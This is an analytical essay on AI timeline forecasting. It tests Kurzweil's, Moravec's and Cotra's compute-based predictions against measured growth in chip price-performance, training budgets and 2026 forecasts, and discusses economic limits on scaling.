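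Another objection is that Kurzweil compares brains with one year's production of computers when he should use all the computers in operation. This is correct but matters less. Suppose computers last five years. If production doubles every year, the installed stock is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 ≈ 1.9 times the latest year's production, which brings the date forward by less than a year. If production doubles every two years, the stock is about 2.8 times annual production and the date comes three years earlier.

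AI Impacts also finds a gap in Kurzweil's treatment of software. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that this would come in time because the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year. But he never worked out how many doublings the job would take, so his argument gives no software date to compare with the hardware date. (Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen disputed the pace itself.) Developers instead built the leading AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, with little use of brain scans.

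### How errors in the threshold move the date

If computing doubles every *D* years and the threshold is wrong by a factor of *F*, the date moves by *D* × log₂ *F* years. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, so it moves the date by about 10*D* years.

| Error in the threshold | Doublings | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 | 7 |
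| 1,000 times (functional or detailed simulation) | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 million times (Moravec's 10¹³ or Kurzweil's 10¹⁹) | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 billion times (Kurzweil's final multiplier) | 30 | 30 | 66 |

Kurzweil's forecast looks sturdier than this because he assumes that growth accelerates. In his formula, if the brain needed a thousand times more computing, the crossing would move only from 2049 to 2055, because doublings come so quickly by then. That holds only if the fast growth happens, and recent price-performance has doubled at a rate much closer to every 2.2 years than every year. Slower growth delays the crossing and also makes any error in the threshold shift the date by more years.

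### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind. A neural network also has to be trained, which takes far more computing than running the finished model for an hour or a day. The largest training runs have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine running at Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second would need more than 300 years to complete one.

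In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose widespread use would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the six biological comparisons, or anchors, she used to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.

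| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
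| Evolution | all animals' computing since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures were far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check by hand. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's figure is much higher, partly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Google had already used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM by 2022, and PaLM was not transformative, so she was right to adjust the raw number upward.

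The three horizon anchors depend on how long it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The result is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company, which would therefore need far more computing to learn from the same number of attempts. Cotra measured this delay in "subjective seconds", the time a person would need to take in the same amount of data, and let it range from one second to a billion. She considered it the largest uncertainty in her forecasting model.

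She then estimated when developers could afford each amount. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing required every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

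That median shifted by decades when she used alternative assumptions. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative estimate had a median of 2090 and her aggressive one 2040, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had changed her mind about two things unrelated to the hardware trend. First, she decided that AI could be transformative without doing nearly all scientific work, because AI that could automate most AI research would soon produce models that could do the rest. Second, she found shorter training horizons more plausible because programming gives quick feedback.

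In 2022 researchers found that developers could get better results from the same computing by using smaller models and more data. This pushed the date later in Cotra's framework, because she had fixed the AI model's size by reference to the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. In the discussion of the update, a commenter objected that a discovery about how to train AI more efficiently is hardly a reason to expect it later. The objection seems right, because a developer who can reach the same ability with a smaller network has no reason to match the brain's size.

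In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the forecast with events. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but far off on the progress of methods. She expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency had about tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, adjusting its rate downwards, and had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. As a result, effective computing (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold.

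This is enough to explain most of the miss. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times as large. Training compute would take 21 years to reach the anchor at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2041 to 2031 with the same anchor. (Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow.) Tom Davidson extended her model in 2023 to also count AI's own contribution to research, and when John Crox put measured growth rates into that version, it gave 2030.

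### Yudkowsky's objection and Moravec's forecast

Moravec's 1988 forecast is a useful test of using the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive, because its deadline has passed. He expected supercomputers to reach his estimate of 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and machines as intelligent as people to arrive at about the same time. The hardware forecast was good, if a little cautious, since Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10¹³ in 2002. By 2011 the fastest supercomputer had also reached Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶. But the AI systems of the time still often misnamed everyday objects in photographs.

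Yudkowsky used this case in 2021 to argue against every forecast that bases its threshold on biology, including Cotra's. He held that the timing of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, what people know about building minds, and how much computing they would need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how it affects the computing needed.

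Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year *t* when *C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)), where *C* is available computing, *K* is knowledge and *R* is the computing required at that level of knowledge. Suppose available computing is a million times too low, a gap of 20 doublings, and doubles every two years. If knowledge doesn't change, the gap closes in 40 years. With the same hardware growth, it closes in just over 13 years if better methods also halve the requirement every year. A discovery that cuts the requirement a thousandfold would shorten that time by nearly seven years.

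Yudkowsky compared computing with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy differently. He argued that they also use computing differently. A neuron fires at most a couple of hundred times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. He was confident that a skilled designer could build a mind with less computing than a brain uses, and that an unskilled one could fail with much more.

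The energy comparison undermines using the brain to set thresholds, but it is a weaker argument against using computing to gauge progress. Larger training runs have improved AI quite predictably since 2020, and there is no similar relationship between AI progress and power use alone.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady yearly improvement could represent *K*. At Cotra's rate, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing could then have matched the AI of 2021, which he found absurd because most of deep learning had not been invented in 2006. Astral Codex Ten replies that Cotra's approach has since held up better than Yudkowsky expected. No completely new method has replaced the training of large networks, and effective computing has remained a useful measure.

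*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a response to that article, disagrees and argues that the models that appeared in 2024 and reason at length before answering are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they made AI more capable without the usual hundredfold jump in training. It also rejects the defence that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Averaging several rough estimates works when each is off by a modest amount. Five factors that are each wrong by about two typically give a combined error of between four and five, because some errors offset others. But nematodes account for over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and their nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind. If a method produces one estimate like that, its other estimates are suspect too.

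Cotra's thresholds remain untested because there is no agreement that transformative AI has arrived. Her estimate of how fast methods would improve was wrong. That estimate belongs to Yudkowsky's second factor, knowledge, and he was right that ignorance of this factor alone could make the predicted date wrong. With better growth rates, the model gives a date of about 2030, close to many current forecasts. This is some evidence that the model's structure was sound, but only some, because forecasters who already expect AI by 2030 will find that date reassuring whether or not the anchors mean anything.

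### Can hardware bound or weight the dates?

Defenders of the anchors often claim less for them than critics suppose. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI the way the model assumes, by brute-force training on long tasks, and that computing was probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out known influences on AI, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data.

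Karnofsky still thought it could show which dates would be surprising. By 2060, on Cotra's figures, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take enormous computing to attempt even once. By 2100, they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Because developers would have that much computing and decades to solve the other problems, he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060 and significantly surprised if it had not arrived by 2100. He put the probability of its arrival at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

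Hardware trends are more reliable for setting this kind of late bound than an early one, because a large surplus of computing lets people succeed even with wasteful methods, while a shortage rules out only the methods they know about. Karnofsky's early range has held up poorly. In 2021 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%, but by 2026 many well-informed forecasters had put it that high.

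A forecaster can also use hardware to assign probabilities to dates without naming a threshold. Suppose the effective computing needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across the next ten orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude that developers cross then adds ten percentage points to the probability of success. If effective computing grows tenfold a year, the probability rises by ten points a year, but if it doubles each year, the probability rises by about three. Cotra reasoned similarly in 2022. Her forecast gave almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 and 1% a year in the following decade, because by then developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a single model and could not keep raising the budget so quickly. This kind of forecast depends on budgets and methods as well as chips, and it produces a range of likelier years.

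### The spread of forecasts in 2026

More recent models largely no longer use the brain to estimate how much computing is needed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the computing needed for its milestones partly from measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again.

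*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of other methods. The table also includes the AI Futures dates, Kurzweil's dates, and an Anthropic prediction that Redwood Research examines in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

| Forecaster | What the forecast dates | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | early 2027 |
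| AI Futures Project | automated coder | mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Kurzweil | human-level AI | 2029 |
| Cotra's model with newer data | transformative AI | about 2030 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | the site's own definition of general AI | about 2033 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | full automation of labour | 2116 |

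The last two dates come from the same survey and differ by 69 years, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job. With a doubling every 2.2 years, the change in wording moved the date as far as an error in the threshold by a factor of more than a billion would. Some of the gap may reflect the time it takes to put a technology to use, but a good part probably comes from how people respond to the question.

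The Metaculus date has also moved, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Hardware can't account for this 37-year shift, since the price of computing fell roughly as Cotra had expected. People changed their minds mostly because AI did more with the computing than they had expected. Sarma and colleagues also mention that forecasters have long tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they are asked. Several of the forecasts in the table now give dates much closer than that, so it will soon be possible to check them.

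### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 AI would reach human level and a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a written conversation that judges can't tell from a person's. He has a $20,000 bet on the test with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor. When IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) reviewed his record, neuroscientists and AI researchers were objecting that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine.

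By late 2026 the forecast looked much better. Cotra's August review found that several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs. In January, Planned Obsolescence had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would outperform the best human experts in every field. By August, AI was reaching her smaller milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) at LessWrong, a discussion site, read the AI Futures charts as giving a roughly even chance that AI would match top experts in all cognitive work by July 2029.

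AI still has a lot to learn in three years. Cotra had seen no AI organise a wedding for 100 guests on its own, and expected weak reliability and judgement to be a serious problem in real projects of that size. A general claim about intellectual work has to cover such projects as well as theorems. On this evidence, 2029 is a reasonable forecast and may even be too late, but Kurzweil hasn't yet been proved right.

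It may also be hard to judge whether a forecast has come true. Kurzweil scored 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct, but IEEE Spectrum showed that his scoring could be flexible. For example, he counted as correct a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common, when they were still a niche product. The bet with Kapor at least fixes a test in advance, although a machine could pass it and still be unable to do many jobs.

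Even a clear success in 2029 would be weak evidence for how Kurzweil derived the date. He assumed it would come from $1,000 machines and brain scans, but developers would have succeeded through expensive training runs and rapidly improving methods.

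## Growth in computing measured against the forecasts

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines lets anyone check his hardware forecast. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he writes the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

*S* = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The curve steepens with time. Its slope in orders of magnitude per year is 0.06 × ln 3.4 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100), where 3.4 is 20.40/6.00. In 2026, the slope is 0.34.

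| Year | $1,000 buys, per second | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 times | 10.5 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 times | 8 months |

### Kurzweil's own update

Kurzweil redrew his chart in 2023 dollars for *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. The formula gives an increase of about 220,000-fold over those eighteen years, roughly 20 times the increase in his data. He describes the new chart as a "roughly straight line" on its logarithmic scale, without the upward bend that made the old curve a double exponential.

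The amount of computing a dollar buys is below the forecast, as is its growth. In a talk transcribed by Singju Post, Kurzweil said that the Google computer at the top of his chart does 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. The formula's value for 2023 is about 80 times higher. Inflation explains a little of this gap. Kurzweil doesn't say which year's dollars the formula uses, but if it uses 2005 dollars, each worth about 1.6 dollars in 2023, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 50.

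He has since quoted a higher number. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* it is half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which he credits in the talk to a newer Nvidia chip. That is still about 45 times below the formula's value for 2024. (His 75 quadrillion-fold gain since 1939 fits this chip. On Science Friday he quoted the same gain with a figure of 135 billion, which would make it only 19 quadrillion-fold.)

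*Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a review of the book by a retired programmer, cautions that the chart's last two points are Google's TPUs, AI chips that customers could lease but not buy, so their price is an estimate. It also notes that the record for the best machine hardly improved between 1978 and 1988, although the reviewer measured an average doubling time of 18.4 months over eighty years.

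Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The formula predicted that $1,000 of computing would match one human brain in 2023, and this seems to have happened on time, but only under a lower estimate of the brain's speed. According to the same review, he now puts it at 10¹⁴ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶, which made the target 100 times easier. The hardware was about 80 times too slow to meet the original target.

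### Number formats and prices

The chart counts every calculation as the same unit, although calculations differ in precision. Chips store numbers in formats of different widths, such as 32, 16 or 8 bits, and can do more operations per second on narrower, less precise numbers. Epoch AI notes in describing its data on more than 180 AI chips that AI developers have moved to narrower formats over time.

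A chip's quoted speed depends heavily on the format of the numbers it processes. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a 2023 LessWrong post, listed Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of that year, at 3,958 trillion operations per second. A reader commenting on the post put the chip's general-purpose speed at up to 67 trillion. The post's figure is for 8-bit numbers on circuits that only multiply tables of numbers, and it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. It is 59 times the reader's figure, a gap equal to more than five years of progress on Kurzweil's curve.

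The next table leaves out the skipped zeros and uses 8-bit operations except in the first row. The figures for late 2025 come from Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar.

| Chip | $1,000 buys, per second | Formula | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in 2023, 32-bit | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4,800 times |
| H100 in 2023 | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 160 times |
| RTX 4090 (a gaming card) in 2023 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 26 times |
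| Average AI chip sold in late 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 570 times |
| Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 220 times |

Correcting for inflation since 2005 would again reduce each shortfall by a factor of about 1.6. Other corrections would increase the shortfalls. The prices exclude the server around the chip or card, and the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. I can find no reasonable choice that eliminates the shortfalls.

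 The average AI chip sold in late 2025 offered about what the formula gives for 2017.

The LessWrong post makes the best case for the steeper curve. It argues that doubling times of two or three years describe only the GPU era, when growth will level off as it did in every earlier paradigm, and that forecasters should trust a curve that has held for 123 years. It adds that competition and mass production can make computing cheaper even if chips don't get faster. Its double exponential projected a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with tenfold for a plain exponential.

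From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, the amount of computing an average dollar bought rose 2.5-fold. At a steady rate, a thousandfold gain in seven years would require about a 15-fold rise over that period, while a tenfold gain would require a 2.5-fold rise. A new paradigm could still produce the thousandfold gain, but it would have to supply the remaining factor of 400 in a little over four years.

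### The record since 1945

Kurzweil's formula fit the growth in computing of its own time much better than it fits growth today. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices, measuring speed relative to a person calculating by hand. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked a series of tests into an index. To check whether the links had distorted the result, a colleague timed a personal computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index, which is very close for such a long series of linked tests.

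*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended this approach to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, and added data on GPUs. The following doubling times are calculated from both sets of results.

| Period | Computers (Nordhaus) | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years | | |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years | | |
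| 1965–75 | 1.9 years | | |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years | | |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 years | | |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | | |
| 2000–05 | | 1.5 years | |
| 2005–15 | | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–22 | | 21 years | 3.7 years |

Kurzweil was right in 2005 that computing per dollar was doubling about every year. But the table shows uneven growth rather than a steady acceleration. The pace was slow before a sharp jump around 1945, fell over the next forty years, and then more than tripled. Kurzweil's smooth curve through the whole century averages out these changes, and the pace dropped again soon after he published it.

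The 21-year doubling time for CPUs exaggerates the slowdown because it averages four tests, including one on which computing became more expensive after 2015. On the two tests that reward a chip for doing many tasks at once, the doubling time was six to seven years. GPUs also slowed, but less. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found a similar slowdown in the cheapest hardware, where a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years at the 2011–2017 rate, compared with four years over the previous quarter-century.

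Measures of past growth also disagree. Nordhaus found that performance across the same 30 machines improved by 24% a year on one standard test and 38% on another. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year from 1986 to 2007. Nordhaus's measure of price-performance grew by about 90% a year over roughly that period. Spending on computers did not fall, so capacity should have grown at least as fast as price-performance. Either at least one of these measures is far off, or they count different things as computing.

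*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, avoids the slowdown by plotting only the best machines. He acknowledges thousands of "invisible dots" below his line, including everything Intel made in the previous fifteen years. That is reasonable if AI is what matters, because AI developers can choose the best chip for their work. It is less reasonable as a record of computing in general, since the machines at the top of the chart now do a narrower job than the ones they replaced. (The very last point, for a chip from the company Mythic, is a prediction for 2026.)

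Jurvetson recommends assuming that the trend will continue for another twenty years as it has for the past 128. His chart shows a 10²¹-fold gain over that period, an average of one doubling every 22 months. Twenty more years at that rate would multiply computing per dollar by about 1,900, whereas under Kurzweil's formula it would grow by a factor of 60 million between 2026 and 2046. Someone can therefore expect the past trend to continue and still reject the curve on which the 2045 date is based.

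### How fast computing is growing now

AI has its own growth rates, which differ greatly depending on what is counted. Except for the first row, the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on November 5, 2026.

| Quantity | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, by date of chip release | 1.37 times | 2.2 years |
| Computing per dollar, weighted by spending | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
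| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times | 5 months |

The first figure comes from a spring 2026 snapshot of the group's data and compares chips by release date, regardless of how many were sold. For the newer, spending-weighted figure, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter, across 24 models, and divides by what buyers paid for them in 2025 dollars. Chips that sell more count for more. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the width of the numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as wide does not count as higher performance.

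That trend covers only twelve quarters, and the 90% range runs from 36% to 66% a year. Computing per dollar grew just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison suggests that growth has been slower than Kurzweil's curve, although the last six quarters alone would appear to match it. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, gives about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out at 49% a year. The formula rises nearly 800-fold over the same nine years.

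Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

All these measures use peak speed, which can be misleading because a chip running an AI agent often has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents, adjusted for those delays, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so peak speed understated progress for this use.

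### Cheaper chips or larger budgets?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Price-performance has grown much more slowly, so most of the increase must come from other sources. Because growth factors multiply, comparing their logarithms shows how much each contributes.

1. The logarithm of fivefold growth is ln 5 = 1.61.
2. For cheaper chips it is ln 1.37 = 0.31 at the lower rate and ln 1.49 = 0.40 at the higher.
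3. Cheaper chips therefore supply between 0.31/1.61 = 20% and 0.40/1.61 = 25% of the growth.
4. The rest is a factor of 3.4 to 3.6 a year, which comes from larger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips.

Over fifteen years, training compute has grown far more than cheaper chips can explain. A 2010 language model took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, nearly ten billion times as much. If computing per dollar grew 37–49% a year, cheaper chips would account for a factor of between 100 and 400 over that period. Developers got the remaining factor of 25 million or more mainly by spending more.

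Training costs give an independent check. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.37 to 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, training compute should grow 4.8- to 5.2-fold a year, which matches the measured rate. But *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which spread the price of the chips over their useful life, found that costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, bigger budgets account for just over half of the growth in compute. After counting cheaper chips, a fifth to a quarter is left for better use of the hardware, such as training with numbers that have fewer bits. Under either estimate, budgets contribute at least twice as much as cheaper chips.

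Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although these figures include the cost of running models that are already trained.

Growth in AI chip sales across the whole industry splits in a similar way between higher spending and cheaper chips. Epoch AI's figures for quarterly spending add up to $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 and $60 billion at the end of 2025, a 16-fold rise. Each dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing power, so the total sold rose about 40-fold, and cheaper chips again accounted for a quarter of the growth. Since 2024 their share has been over 40%, because spending has grown more slowly.

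Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer. The computing power that developers use at one time for a frontier run has grown about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. That leaves roughly another factor of two a year in total training compute to come from running the chips longer and using them better, although the two growth rates cover somewhat different sets of models. A company can't keep doubling the length of its runs for many years if it wants to release the results.

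### What is left for miniaturisation

Computing has become cheaper because of specialised circuits and changes in chipmakers' profit margins, as well as smaller transistors. On Burg and Ausubel's figures, transistor density grew 29% a year, doubling about every 33 months. Even if that pace continued and the price of a square millimetre of chip never rose, smaller transistors would account for only 16% of the growth in training compute.

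A forecast that dates the singularity by how fast transistors shrink therefore omits most of what has increased the computing used for AI. The next table shows how long training compute would take to grow another thousandfold if one of its two sources of growth stopped.

| From now on | Growth a year | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5 times | 4.3 |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | 3.4–3.6 times | 5.3–5.7 |
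| Only chips keep improving | 1.37–1.49 times | 17–22 |

An end to chip progress would cause a delay of about a year, while an end to budget growth, longer training runs and better use of chips would cause a delay of well over a decade. The two sources of growth aren't fully independent, since companies might be less willing to expand their budgets if each dollar stopped buying more computing. Critics who expect AI to stall soon because Moore's law is ending are relying on the smaller source, as are enthusiasts who expect AI to keep its pace because chips will keep improving.

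The date that Kurzweil's method gives depends heavily on the growth curve used. Under his formula, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, his threshold, in 2049. If computing power per $1,000 instead starts from his 2023 chart and doubles every sixteen months, it reaches the threshold in about 2076. If it starts from the average AI chip of late 2025 and grows 49% a year, it gets there in the early 2090s.

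His forecast for total production, 10²⁶ calculations per second from each year's new computers by the early 2030s, holds up much better. At the late-2025 rate, a year's worth of AI chips could together perform about 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 10²⁶ in about 2034, slightly later than he forecast. But with price-performance improving 49% a year, buyers would by then have to spend about $19 trillion a year on AI chips, roughly a sixth of today's world economic output.

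## Physical and economic limits on growth

Economic limits will probably slow the growth of AI computing before physical limits do, because most of that growth has come from bigger budgets, which now amount to a noticeable share of the world economy. Conventional chips probably have another decade or two of efficiency gains left. The ultimate physical limits are much further off, although Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is high enough to run into one of them.

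### When one training run would cost 1% of world output

The online reference Longterm Wiki lists a projection that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. By comparison, world output is about $120 trillion a year, so 1% of it is about $1.2 trillion.

1. Going from $1 billion to $1.2 trillion is a 1,200-fold rise.
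2. At 3.5-fold a year, that takes ln 1,200 / ln 3.5 = 7.09 / 1.25 = 5.7 years.
3. Counting from the start of 2027, a single run would cost 1% of world output in the second half of 2032.

If costs grow only 2.4-fold a year, the lower of the two measured rates, the date moves to early 2035. A starting cost ten times higher would bring the date forward by less than two years.

The trend would probably break before then, because someone must buy the hardware up front. If the hardware lasts five years and a run takes six months, the run uses a tenth of the hardware's life, so a run costing $1.2 trillion needs $12 trillion of hardware. By the same arithmetic, the largest run of mid-2030 would need about $830 billion of hardware, which is what five of the biggest technology companies together plan to invest in total in 2026.

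### Capital spending in 2026

The 2026 figure comes from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which adds up the companies' own spending plans: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The total of up to $828 billion is about 0.7% of world output.

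*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. If all five kept up that growth, they would be spending over 4% of today's world output in 2029 and nearly 8% in 2030. But several banks expect much slower growth. They forecast about $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027, only a fifth more than the five companies plan to spend in 2026.

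Most of the companies can no longer pay for all this from their own earnings. In the third quarter, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, all of the five except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in. On October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about the spending and partly because of Intel's poor forecast.

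Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes an August case study of Anthropic that found financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. Demand for AI output also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But a company that relies on lenders has to keep persuading them, and lenders can change their minds faster than a chipmaker can change its production plans.

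### Data centres, power and chip factories

Even a company with plenty of money may have to wait for data centre capacity. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering it. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how the wait grows with the size of the investment.

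| Investment in computing | What the developer has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | have a new leading-edge factory built | 4–5 years |

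Each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds roughly a year to the lead time for building it. Longer lead times slow growth because investors facing uncertain returns want to see what one stage of expansion earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and that total was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

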